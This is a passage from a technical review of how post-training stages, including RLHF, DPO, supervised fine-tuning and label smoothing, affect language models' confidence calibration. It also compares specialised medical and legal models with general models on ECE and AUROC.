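However, the corrected models' confidence scores were not much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. With direct answers, AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.61 for both methods, and standard RLHF did better on several tests. On professional knowledge, the lower of the two ECEs was still 0.33.

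Another weakness of the second formula is that its reward is linear in the stated confidence s. A model therefore does best by stating full confidence when its expected score is above average and zero confidence when it is below. Unlike a proper scoring rule, the formula never gives the highest expected reward to an intermediate confidence such as 70%.

### The case against instruction tuning

In an earlier study, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) came to a different conclusion about which stage is responsible. They fine-tuned the original LLaMA 7B on instructions and measured its ECE after each of three passes over the data. They took confidence from the model's probabilities in three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and choosing an option letter in MMLU.

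Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, and the harm grew with more passes over the training data. It was greatest with Alpaca, a set of instructions and replies generated by an OpenAI model. It was smaller with conversations written by volunteers, and on MMLU the model was better calibrated after one pass over these than the base model was.

The researchers then took the model that had completed three passes over Alpaca and applied RLHF for three more. ECE did not increase significantly on any task. They concluded that RLHF might do no further harm to a model that has already been instruction-tuned.

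The researchers did not test the two stages equally, however. For RLHF, they used LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. In their instruction-tuning experiments, LoRA harmed calibration much less than training all the parameters, often changing ECE by only about 0.001 from one pass to the next. RLHF may have looked harmless partly because they used LoRA for it. The preferences also came from GPT-4 rather than people, so the experiment did not test whether human raters reward confidence.

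### One model after every stage

Huang and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of training stages, testing four versions of Llama 3.1 8B from the openly documented Tulu 3 project. They defined confidence as the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities and counted how many of the 22,267 questions each version answered with at least 95% confidence. All four versions gave answers of about three tokens, so length should not distort the comparison.

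| Version | Right, with confidence of 95% or more | Wrong, with confidence of 95% or more | Share of these confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% of questions | 63 answers | 4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 258 | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 621 | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 24.6% | 852 | 13% |

The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, is the most useful for judging calibration. A calibrated model should be wrong in no more than 5% of the answers it gives at 95% confidence or higher. The base model meets this standard. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO each add about four percentage points to the error rate, and the final stage adds about two. DPO produced more confident wrong answers than supervised fine-tuning in raw counts, but it also produced many more confident answers that were right.

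Huang and colleagues also tested a series based on Mistral 7B, in which supervised fine-tuning appears to reduce confident errors from 186 to 13 before DPO raises them to 655. These counts are not comparable because the answers differ too much in length, averaging about 3 tokens for the base model, 10 to 13 for the supervised version and 29 to 41 for the DPO version. Whole sentences seldom reach 95% confidence, even when the model has high confidence in the fact, because the same fact can be phrased in several ways.

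The chat format may also account for some of the apparent damage from supervised fine-tuning, since models usually learn the format at this stage. Huang and colleagues counted the very confident errors that three post-trained models made with the chat format and with plain text.

| Model | Base model | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
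| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

They conclude that changes to the parameters account for most of the increase. Their counts support this only for Mistral 7B, and only narrowly, with 51% of the increase appearing without the chat format, compared with 34% for Qwen3 8B and 15% for Llama 3 8B. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, by contrast, found that the format accounts for only a small part of the rise in ECE on multiple-choice questions. The format may matter more when the model has to write an answer than when it only picks a letter. A count of answers with confidence above 95% can also change sharply when confidence rises by a few points.

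### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in the model, the training data, the condition of the model before preference training, and the kind of confidence they measured.

| Study | Model | Before preference training | Confidence measured | Effect of preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA 7B | Three passes over Alpaca had already damaged calibration | Probability of the next token or option letter | No significant further harm |
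| Leng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Average stated confidence already 86% to 99% | Stated confidence | Confidence rose by up to 2.3 points |
| *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* | Mistral 7B | Fairly well calibrated | Agreement in meaning among 50 samples | Clear miscalibration after DPO |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 8% of very confident answers wrong | Average token probability | Share wrong rose to 12% after DPO |

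Differences in how well calibrated the models were before preference training seem to explain much of the disagreement. Preference training did the most visible damage to models that were fairly well calibrated after supervised fine-tuning, and the least to models that were already overconfident. A model whose stated confidence averages 99% has almost no room to become more confident, so finding that RLHF does it little further harm is weak evidence that RLHF is harmless in general.

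The effect of training also depends on how confidence is measured, because the mechanisms act on different signals. Preference collapse affects answer probabilities, while a reward model's bias towards confident language affects what the model writes. RLHF could leave the calibration of option probabilities about the same and still teach the model to sound more certain. Zhu and colleagues measured only probabilities, so they would not have detected this change in language. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also point to sycophancy, which can make a model's confidence depend on what the user believes.

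The instruction data probably explain another part of the overconfidence. Supervised fine-tuning seriously damaged calibration after repeated passes over Alpaca but did much less damage in the Mistral 7B series, although both use the same kind of loss. The loss itself is therefore unlikely to be the cause, but the models differ in too many other ways to tell how much the data mattered.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) controls for some of these differences by training one assistant, Qwen3 4B, on the same data in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Earlier reinforcement learning had left the assistant's confidence poorly calibrated. Supervised fine-tuning restored its calibration, but DPO and further reinforcement learning did not. The further reinforcement learning did raise accuracy.

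The result supports the argument from proper losses, but the supervised training had two features that favour good calibration and that ordinary instruction tuning usually lacks. The data included tasks in which the model had to judge its own answers, and for mathematics and trivia the model learned from its own correct answers instead of another author's.

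## What decides whether supervised fine-tuning helps or harms

Supervised fine-tuning improved calibration in some of the experiments described so far and worsened it in others, although nearly all used the same kind of loss. To find out why, researchers have fine-tuned the same model several times, varying the training examples, the length of training or the target probability for each answer.

### Why confidence keeps rising

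For a question with K possible answers, the cross-entropy loss is

−Σₖ qₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the model's probability for answer k and qₖ is the target. In standard fine-tuning, the target is 1 for the answer in the training data and 0 for every other answer, so the loss is just −log p, where p is the probability of the right answer.

Training lowers this loss by changing the model's raw scores. The derivative of the loss with respect to the right answer's score is p − 1, so each update raises that score in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.4 when p is 60% and 0.05 when p is 95%. The updates shrink as p rises, but they keep raising the score even after the right answer has the highest probability and accuracy has stopped improving.

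Cross-entropy is a proper loss, but each training question comes with one answer labeled as certain, so the loss on that question is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 100%. The model becomes overconfident if the certainty it learns on these questions carries over to questions it gets wrong.

Suppose a model gives 80% to one of four options on every question, splits the rest evenly, and is right on 80% of new questions. We fine-tune it only on questions it already gets right. Training can lower the loss on these questions from 0.22 to 0.02 by doubling all the raw scores, which turns 80% into 98%. On new questions, accuracy is still 80%, but the average loss rises from 0.72 to 1.01 and ECE from 0 to 0.18.

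### Familiar and new questions

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, tested whether fine-tuning's effect on calibration depends on what the model already knows. They sorted OpenBookQA's training questions with a method from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* The method is to ask the model each question in ten prompts with different worked examples, and also to sample answers with some randomness. A question counts as known if the model's most likely answer is right in all ten prompts, and as unknown if the model never gets it right. Wang and colleagues left out the questions in between.

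One experiment fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on six question sets of equal size, with the share of known questions rising from zero to 100% in steps of one fifth. Calibration worsened as that share rose, both on OpenBookQA and on two tests the model had not trained on, ARC-Challenge and MathQA. Replacing a fifth of the unknown questions with known ones was enough to raise ECE. Accuracy showed no regular trend.

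The training curves match the mechanism above. During training on known questions, test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept climbing, whereas the two rose together during training on unknown questions. The model trained on known questions was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones by confidence, which averaged above 85% for both. At step 600, its AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the model trained on unknown questions, and rescaling would do little to close this gap.

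Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 2 13B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They also found it in Llama 3 when they updated all the model's parameters instead of a small added set, and when they trained the model on medical exam questions rewritten without answer options. All these models were already assistants, so the results are about further training, not about turning a base model into an assistant. The paper's results tables contain no scores from before fine-tuning, so they don't show whether training on unknown questions improves calibration or just damages it less than training on known ones.

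Wang and colleagues suggest that known questions fit what the model learned in pretraining, so its confidence quickly overfits, while unknown questions force it to change how it chooses between answers. The way they selected the questions may also contribute to the difference. The model is right on every known question, so training on them never penalizes certainty. Training on unknown questions does penalize high confidence at first, because the model starts out wrong on all of them. This would help explain why Xiao and colleagues could repair overconfident assistants by training them on exam questions that they often got wrong. But selection can't be the whole explanation, because it predicts that models trained only on unknown questions would be underconfident, and these were the best calibrated.

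### Deleting or restraining familiar questions

Deleting known questions from the training data did not reliably improve calibration. Removing a quarter of them improved calibration on ARC-Challenge but worsened it on OpenBookQA, although accuracy rose as more were removed. Deletion also shrinks the training set, which the experiment with six equal-sized sets avoided.

Wang and colleagues instead kept all the questions and restrained the model's confidence only on those it knew. Sampling many answers to every question during training would be too slow, so their method, CogCalib, counts a question as known if the loss on its right answer is below a threshold. It updates the threshold as training proceeds, so a question can become known once the model has learned it. This rule agreed with whether the model got the question right about 99% of the time for multiple choice and 84% for open questions.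 CogCalib then adds a term to the loss that discourages extreme probabilities, but only for known questions.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, trained and tested on the same kind of question. The added term is label smoothing, explained in the last part of this section. WinoGrande consists of pronoun puzzles, and BoolQ consists of yes/no questions.

| Test | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, selective restraint | ECE, standard | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, selective restraint |
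|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84.8% | 85.6% | 0.112 | 0.099 | 0.025 |
| ARC-Challenge | 81.4% | 81.6% | 0.165 | 0.123 | 0.048 |
| WinoGrande, small training set | 78.0% | 80.1% | 0.205 | 0.154 | 0.089 |
| WinoGrande, medium training set | 84.5% | 84.5% | 0.148 | 0.115 | 0.041 |
| BoolQ | 90.1% | 90.2% | 0.095 | 0.077 | 0.020 |

ECE fell by more than half on every test without any loss of accuracy. The advantage over temperature scaling is less certain, because that baseline looks weak. A single temperature removed at most a quarter of the calibration error here, compared with 82% to 93% in Mariya's study of medical questions. Some temperature will always bring an overconfident model's average confidence down to its accuracy, so such small improvements suggest the temperatures were poorly fitted.

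Part of the improvement carried over to other subjects. After training on OpenBookQA, ECE on business, culture, history and psychology questions was 0.10 to 0.15 with selective restraint and 0.18 to 0.23 without it. The paper prints identical figures for Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B in this test, so one set must be a mistake, and the evidence for other models is incomplete.

The effect of the extra term also depended on which questions it was applied to. Accuracy fell when Wang and colleagues applied it to every question, or to a random selection of the same size. They also trained Llama 3 on either 1,000 known or 1,000 unknown medical questions. Restraining confidence on the unknown questions consistently lowered accuracy in other subjects, but restraining it on the known questions made little difference.

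### New facts and false answers

Wang and colleagues' results seem to support training on unfamiliar material, but Gekhman and colleagues warn against it. Gekhman's team fine-tuned a model on questions it had to answer from memory and varied the share of facts that were new to the model. The model learned the new facts slowly. Once it had learned them, it gave more false answers about facts it had learned before fine-tuning, and the problem grew with the share of new facts. Stopping training early largely avoided the harm.

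Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in newer models. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it could already recall (known) and 8,000 it could not (unknown), such as the capital of a state or the language of a book, and tested it on other known facts. Accuracy on these reached 93% in the first one or two passes through the data, then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy ended at 96%.

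Further experiments with invented facts suggest that new facts interfere with similar old ones. After learning that a made-up town with a realistic name was in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the researchers replaced the names with random identifiers, the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts, so the number of new facts is unlikely to be the main cause of forgetting. Penalizing the model for drifting from an earlier version's probabilities reduced the loss of accuracy from 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

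These findings concern accuracy, not calibration, so they don't contradict Wang and colleagues'. A model that gets 78% of old facts right at 78% confidence makes many more errors than one that gets 96% right at 99% confidence, but it is better calibrated. Training on new facts could therefore cause more errors while bringing confidence closer to accuracy.

There could be a real conflict over calibration on the old facts, which neither Gekhman and colleagues nor Kaplan and colleagues measured. If confidence in those facts stayed at 97% while accuracy fell from 96% to 78%, ECE would rise from 0.01 to 0.19. There is some reason to expect this. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that learning a new fact makes its answer more probable even in unrelated contexts, and errors of this kind could come with high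 confidence.

The studies do disagree about accuracy, since Wang and colleagues' models became more accurate as the researchers removed known questions. The type of question probably matters, because practice on one science problem can help a model with another, while learning one town's location doesn't help it locate another town. Specialist fields contain both kinds of material, so a medical model might gain from unfamiliar diagnostic problems but lose some of its existing knowledge by memorizing unfamiliar drug names.

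### Length of training and number of examples

Choices developers make for practical reasons, such as how long to train and on how many examples, can also change how useful a model's confidence is. *Confident in a Confidence Score*, the study of 216 combinations of model, task and confidence measure, varied both. In its main comparison, before and after fine-tuning, confidence became less useful in 112 combinations and more useful in 104, but only 43 of the declines and 47 of the improvements were statistically significant.

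These counts use the prediction-rejection ratio, which is based on the average quality of the outputs that remain as the least confident ones are discarded first. A score of 1 means confidence ranks the outputs perfectly by quality, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Like AUROC, the ratio depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not their level.

The nearly even split is also partly an artefact, because some of the 12 measures, such as entropy, are high when the model is unsure, and the researchers did not reverse their sign. For BART, a small older model, the score on reading comprehension questions rose by 0.63 with average token probability and fell by 0.64 with average token entropy. Both numbers reflect nearly the same change, but the researchers counted one as an improvement and the other as a deterioration.

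Average token probability avoids this problem, and its ranking improved after fine-tuning in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task. It improved in 11 of the 12 combinations for translation and reading comprehension, but got worse in 4 of the 6 for mathematics. The overall counts therefore understate how often fine-tuning helped ranking.

Comparisons with the original models can also mislead, because those models often weren't attempting the task before fine-tuning. The researchers therefore also compared the model after one pass over the data with the final version. Of the 216 combinations, 110 got worse between those two points, but only two significantly. So most of the large changes happened during the first pass, when a model is also learning what kind of output the task requires.

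Later passes could still matter in individual cases. Over ten passes, the ratio fell by as much as 0.29 from one pass to the next, so a developer who chooses when to stop by accuracy alone may end up with a model whose confidence is much less informative. The researchers also trained on 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples. The number of examples made a significant difference in 31 of the 216 combinations, but in only 13 when they fixed training at 2,500 steps, so part of the apparent effect of more data came from longer training.

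Confidence, measured separately as average log-probability, rose with more passes over the training data, as expected from the cross-entropy loss. On reading comprehension, confidence rose without better answers in 36% to 47% of the changes from one pass to the next, and with better answers in only 4% to 19%. Some of the increases without better answers were harmless, because an answer that is already right cannot improve.

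A base model's confidence may also be a poor guide to its confidence after fine-tuning. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on nine mixtures of data, gave them the same instruction tuning, and checked whether the mixtures that produced the most confident base models also produced the most confident tuned ones. Across 20 tests, the average correlation was 0.66 for models with 240 million parameters and 0.41 for models with a billion. This suggests that prediction gets harder as models grow, but the study compared only two sizes, both far smaller than current assistants.

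### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the target that pushes confidence towards 100%. It takes a small share β of the target probability and spreads it evenly over all K possible answers:

target for answer k = (1 − β)qₖ + β/K.

With β = 0.1 and four options, the target is 92.5% for the right answer and 2.5% for each of the others. The derivative for the right answer's score becomes p − 0.925, so training lowers the right answer's probability whenever it is above 92.5%. When a language model generates text, K is the size of its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens, so the target for the right token is almost exactly 90%.

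Label smoothing makes a perfectly trained model slightly underconfident, because the smoothed loss is not a proper loss for the original answers. If an option has a 70% chance of being right, the expected loss is lowest when the model gives it 0.9 × 70% + 2.5% = 65.5%. Label smoothing helps when ordinary fine-tuning would have made the model overconfident by a larger amount.

In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) tested label smoothing during instruction tuning. They trained three models on each of three instruction datasets, with and without smoothing at β = 0.1. The table shows ECE on MMLU.

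| Instruction data | Mistral 7B, standard | Mistral 7B, smoothed | Llama 3 8B, standard | Llama 3 8B, smoothed | Gemma 2 2B, standard | Gemma 2 2B, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.134 | 0.094 | 0.113 | 0.073 | 0.343 | 0.125 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.096 | 0.028 | 0.050 | 0.012 | 0.341 | 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | 0.071 | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.016 | 0.353 | 0.016 |

Smoothing lowered ECE in all nine cases and changed accuracy by about one point at most. The instruction data can also matter a lot when the model and loss stay the same. In the standard columns, Llama 3's ECE was three times as high after Alpaca as after OpenHermes, though its accuracy was nearly equal (64% and 65%). This fits the damage that Zhu and colleagues saw after repeated passes over Alpaca. But for Gemma, the choice of data made almost no difference.

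The benefit shrank in smaller models. When Huang, Lu and Zeng tuned Llama 3 models with 8, 3 and 1 billion parameters on the same instructions, smoothing helped the largest most and the smallest least. They argue that a small model with a large vocabulary can't concentrate its probability enough to become very overconfident. The entropy of its predictions, which is zero when one token has 100%, has a lower limit that scales roughly as

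V × exp(−ρ√D),

where V is the size of the vocabulary, D is the length of the internal vector from which the model computes its scores, and ρ limits how large those scores can be. Smoothing only corrects overconfidence, so it has little to offer a model that isn't overconfident.

Gemma 2 2B doesn't fit this explanation. It has a larger vocabulary than Llama 3 and a short internal vector, but it was the most overconfident of the three models in the table and gained the most from smoothing. The researchers attribute this to a cap that Gemma 2 places on its raw scores. Under their formula, however, a cap lowers ρ and raises the limit on entropy, which should make overconfidence harder. The theory may still explain the Llama results, but it doesn't reliably predict which models need smoothing.

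Label smoothing did much worse in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used it as a baseline on four finished assistants. On exam questions like those in training, ECE after smoothing ranged from 0.05 to 0.19, and temperature scaling did better on three of the four models. The smoothed models' average accuracy on five general tests also fell by 13.6 to 15.5 points.

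The results were even worse on open questions. Jin and colleagues trained the assistants on one set of trivia questions and tested them on another, measuring confidence by how often repeated answers agreed. Calibration error was between 0.05 and 0.14 for the original assistants and between 0.30 and 1.00 after smoothing. An error of 1.00 means that a model repeated the same answer to each question and was always wrong. Training had evidently broken that model, so its result is weak evidence about smoothing done well. The two studies also trained models differently. Huang, Lu and Zeng smoothed the targets while teaching models to follow a wide range of instructions, whereas Jin and colleagues retrained finished assistants on narrow sets of questions, 2,000 in the case of the exams. Adapting an assistant to a single field is more like what Jin and colleagues did.

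## Whether specialised models are more overconfident than general ones

Controlled experiments show that fine-tuning can move calibration in either direction. But most people who want a medical or legal model use one that someone else has released. Some of these models are more overconfident than the general models researchers compare them with, and others are less so.

In most comparisons, the specialised and general models differ in more than their field. The specialised model may have been developed from a different starting model, may have gone through other training stages, or may be more or less accurate on the test. The most informative studies compare a specialised model with the model it was developed from.

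### Specialists and their parents

Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues (2024) made BioMistral, a medical model, by continuing the pretraining of Mistral 7B Instruct, a general assistant, on research articles. They compared the two models on medical multiple-choice questions that they had machine-translated into seven languages. BioMistral's ECE was 0.014 to 0.033 lower than Mistral 7B Instruct's in six languages and 0.016 higher in Chinese. Averaged over all seven, ECE was 0.152 for BioMistral and 0.172 for Mistral 7B Instruct.

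This comparison isolates the effect of specialisation fairly well because the developers added a single training stage, without preference training, and the two models were about equally accurate. But the improvement is small, and translated questions are a poor match for a model trained mainly on English articles.

The same test shows how much the choice of parent can matter. BioMedGPT-LM-7B, another medical model, was less accurate than BioMistral in English but had an ECE of 0.043 to 0.053, about 0.10 lower. That difference is about five times the one between BioMistral and its parent. Labrak and colleagues suggest that the Llama parents of such rival models were better calibrated to begin with.

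A more recent comparison is less favourable to specialised models. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical, a medical model, against the general Llama 3.1 8B assistant. In one test, the models chose the definition of a medical term from five options. UltraMedical got 74.1% right and the general model 76.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the other test, the models decided whether a word in a hospital note was jargon that a layperson was unlikely to understand. Guessing would get 50% right, UltraMedical got 53.1% and the general model got 58.8%.

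UltraMedical was more overconfident than the general model on both tests, with lower accuracy among high-confidence answers. It was also more confident in its wrong answers. On the jargon questions that only one of the models got wrong, the average gap between the raw scores of the two options was 1.64 for the general model's errors and 3.04 for UltraMedical's. Gaps of that size correspond to probabilities of about 84% and 95% for the wrong option.

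UltraMedical's jargon errors may come from a bias towards answering "jargon" rather than from general overconfidence. The models disagreed on 565 of the 2,990 questions, and in 563 of them UltraMedical called the word jargon and the general model did not. It marked "tablet" and "addiction" as jargon. When Keng and Sun changed how much each part of the network contributed to the answer, UltraMedical's accuracy rose to 56.1%, largely because they had almost switched off two parts that push it towards "jargon". The general model has the same two parts, so medical training seems to have amplified an existing bias. We can infer little from this bias about how the model would handle a diagnosis. The definition test is better evidence of overconfidence because the bias cannot explain its result.

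Keng and Sun caution that the difference could come from UltraMedical's training data and procedure rather than from its medical content as such. They tried to train their own controlled version, but the resulting models were not reliable enough to use.

*Parameter-Efficient Legal Domain Adaptation* (Li, Bhambhoria and Zhu, 2022), an older legal study, also includes a same-parent comparison. It fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small general model that sorts texts into categories instead of writing answers, on up to 256 labelled examples, with and without further pretraining on unlabelled text from the same source. It also fine-tuned LEGAL-BERT, a separate model trained on formal legal documents. The table gives the ECE of each.

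| Test | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with further legal pretraining | LEGAL-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from Reddit's legal advice forum | 0.158 | 0.152 | 0.454 |
| Questions from Law Stack Exchange | 0.243 | 0.214 | 0.165 |
| European Court of Human Rights cases | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.245 |

Legal pretraining changed RoBERTa's ECE by less than 0.03 on every test. LEGAL-BERT's results varied much more, with better calibration than RoBERTa on two of the tests and far worse calibration on Reddit, where people write informally.

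Overconfidence alone cannot explain LEGAL-BERT's ECE of 0.454 if its accuracy on the Reddit questions was close to its F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, which was 70%. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so at 70% accuracy overconfidence could add at most 0.30 to the ECE. The remaining 0.15 or more would have to come from answers on which the model was underconfident.

### Seven pairs of medical and general models

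In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) compared medical models with general ones of the same family and size. They used 100 questions from each of two medical sets, DiagnosisQA and the harder MedQA, and measured confidence from the probabilities of the five option letters. They report average confidence and accuracy, but not ECE. The table shows confidence minus accuracy in percentage points, so positive numbers mean overconfidence. A model's ECE is at least the size of this gap.

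| General and medical model | DiagnosisQA, general | DiagnosisQA, medical | MedQA, general | MedQA, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B and MedQwen2.5 | 0 | +2 | +13 | +12 |
| Qwen2.5 3B and MedQwen2.5 | +31 | +31 | +50 | +50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and MedQwen2.5 | +17 | −1 | +40 | +8 |
| Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 Biomedical | +3 | +7 | +13 | +1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B and MedLLaMA 3.2 | −13 | +1 | −3 | +3 |
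| Llama 3.1 8B and MedLLaMA3 | 0 | +11 | −4 | +19 |
| Mistral 7B and BioMistral | +38 | +11 | +53 | +22 |

The gap moved towards overconfidence in six of the 14 comparisons, moved away from it in six, and stayed the same in two. With only 100 questions per set, the margin of error on each accuracy figure is up to about 10 points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The two Qwen2.5 3B models had the same accuracy and average confidence to two decimal places, which suggests that medical training barely changed the model.

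The general models' own calibration may explain part of the pattern. Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B were very overconfident, and their medical counterparts were much less so. Llama 3.1 8B was close to calibrated, so it had more room to get worse. That would also fit the result for UltraMedical, which Keng and Sun compared with a Llama 3.1 model.

Two medical models related to Llama, each with 8 billion parameters, erred in opposite directions on MedQA. MediChat-LLaMA3 was 24 points overconfident, while Meditron 3 was 9 points underconfident. The starting model alone therefore does not determine whether a medical model is overconfident. How developers train a medical model seems to matter more than whether they train one.

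Some comparisons also use the wrong version of the general model. Alkaeed and colleagues compared BioMistral with version 0.2 of Mistral 7B, but BioMistral was built from version 0.1. BioMistral appeared 27 to 31 points less overconfident in their comparison, while a comparison with version 0.1 found an average ECE difference of only 0.02. The two comparisons also used different questions and prompts, but most of the apparent benefit could come from the difference between Mistral versions.

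The study mainly tested whether models change their answers when a patient's case is reworded. Most differences between medical and general models were not statistically significant. On DiagnosisQA, rewording changed confidence significantly less in two medical models than in their general counterparts, and significantly more in a third. All three differences were below 1.5 percentage points.

### Specialists with different ancestors

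Some of the largest differences have come from comparisons between less closely related models. In *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked four models to answer 1,179 closed-ended questions about medical images and state their confidence. The table shows the results averaged over three sets of questions.

| Model | Type | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | Medical | 0.443 | 0.495 |
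| LLaVA-NeXT | General | 0.327 | 0.564 |
| Molmo | General | 0.277 | 0.519 |
| MedVLM-R1 | Medical | 0.256 | 0.496 |

Du and colleagues contrast LLaVA-Med with Molmo and suggest that supervised fine-tuning on medical data may harm calibration. LLaVA-NeXT is a closer match because it also uses a Mistral 7B language model, and comparing LLaVA-Med with it reduces the difference from 0.17 to 0.12. The other medical model, MedVLM-R1, had the lowest ECE of all four, but it was trained with reinforcement learning, so the results may reflect the training method rather than the field. Both medical models had an AUROC close to 0.5, which means their confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones. MedVLM-R1's lower ECE could therefore mean only that it got more answers right.

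General models are overconfident about medical images too. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight general models, measuring confidence by how often 20 repeated answers agreed. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 19 to 34 points, and larger models were not reliably better calibrated. A medical model's overconfidence on these questions is therefore weak evidence that specialised models are more overconfident, unless a general model is tested for comparison.

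The medical models Meditron-7B and MeLLaMA-13B were better calibrated than the general open models in *Fact or Guesswork?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on simple medical facts, such as whether a drug is unsuitable for a certain condition. Their reliability curves were closer to the diagonal, although Meditron was still overconfident when its confidence was between 40% and 80%.

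Both also got more of the statements right, scoring above 80%, while the average for each family of general open models was between 59% and 71%. The test contained three false statements for every true one, so a model that always answered "false" would have scored 75%, which is higher than any of those averages. The general open models' poor calibration may be better evidence that they lacked medical knowledge than that medical training makes a model's confidence more accurate.

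*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) found that the confidence of biomedical models was not consistently more reliable than that of general ones. The study compared ten open models, two of them biomedical, on 1,810 questions from 11 clinical specialties. The models wrote full answers, so the test is closer to ordinary use than one that reads the probabilities of option letters. The study measured confidence from token probabilities, the models' own statements and how widely ten repeated answers varied.

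The specialised models were not consistently more accurate than the general ones. OpenBioLLM, a biomedical model with 70 billion parameters, was less accurate than the general Llama 3.1 70B in seven of the 11 specialties. In speech and language pathology, all ten models answered only 27% to 35% of the questions correctly, where guessing would get 25%. An average over all specialties would hide how unreliable high confidence is in this one.

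Small models built for one task are often better calibrated than large general models. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) compared specialist classifiers with general language models at finding inconsistencies in medical scan reports. Specialist classifiers with six or more layers had an ECE of about 0.03, but a four-layer one had an ECE of 0.165. Among the general models, ECE ranged from 0.085 for Qwen3 32B to 0.185 for Gemma 3 27B. This comparison does little to isolate the effect of specialisation, because the classifiers differ from chat assistants in much more than their knowledge of radiology.

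A recent legal comparison has the same weakness. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to choose the right legal holding (a court's ruling on a point of law) and state its confidence. Its ECE was 0.29. When none of the options was right, it still picked one 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 91%. The researchers separately fine-tuned a small legal model on 42,509 labelled questions, and its calibration error was 0.043. But the small model had learned from questions like those in the test, and it did not state its confidence in words.

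Legal pretraining can help or hurt a model, depending on which law it covers. In *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), small models predicted the outcomes of European human rights cases. A model pretrained on Indian and American case law had lower F1 scores than a general model on all three tasks, while models whose legal pretraining included cases from the European court did better than the general one. Santosh and colleagues conclude that a varied legal corpus improves calibration, but they measured discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its correct predictions from its incorrect ones. The study therefore does not show which models were more overconfident.

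### Differences in accuracy

A difference in accuracy can make one model look better calibrated than another. UltraMedical was 5.7 percentage points less accurate than the general model on the jargon test. If both models were overconfident at every confidence level and equally confident on average, this difference alone would make UltraMedical's ECE 0.057 higher. The wider score gaps on UltraMedical's errors suggest that confidence differed too, but its lower accuracy could still explain part of its worse calibration.

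The specialised models were more accurate on the test of medical facts. Accuracy alone would therefore predict the direction of both UltraMedical's poor result and the good results of Meditron and MeLLaMA.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, that models were most overconfident on hard tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. The results of Alkaeed and colleagues fit this well, since 14 of the 16 models they tested leaned more toward overconfidence on the harder MedQA questions than on DiagnosisQA. A specialised model tested on difficult questions in its field can thus look more overconfident than a general model tested on easier ones, even if training had the same effect on both.

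### Differences in scoring

The way researchers turn a model's scores into confidence can reverse a comparison between models. In *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule*, Rasmussen and Qin (2026) had BioMistral and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 label sentences from medical abstracts as background, objective, methods, results or conclusions. They scored each label in two ways, by summing the log-probabilities of its tokens and by averaging them. For each method, they then converted the five scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. The table gives the average ECE over six combinations of prompt and numerical precision.

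| Model | ECE, summed | ECE, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | 0.097 | 0.290 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.237 | 0.096 |

The medical model looks better calibrated with one method and worse with the other, although accuracy changed by at most 1.4 points. The labels are three to five tokens long, so averaging divides each label's total log-probability by its number of tokens, which is roughly the same as temperature scaling with a temperature between 3 and 5.

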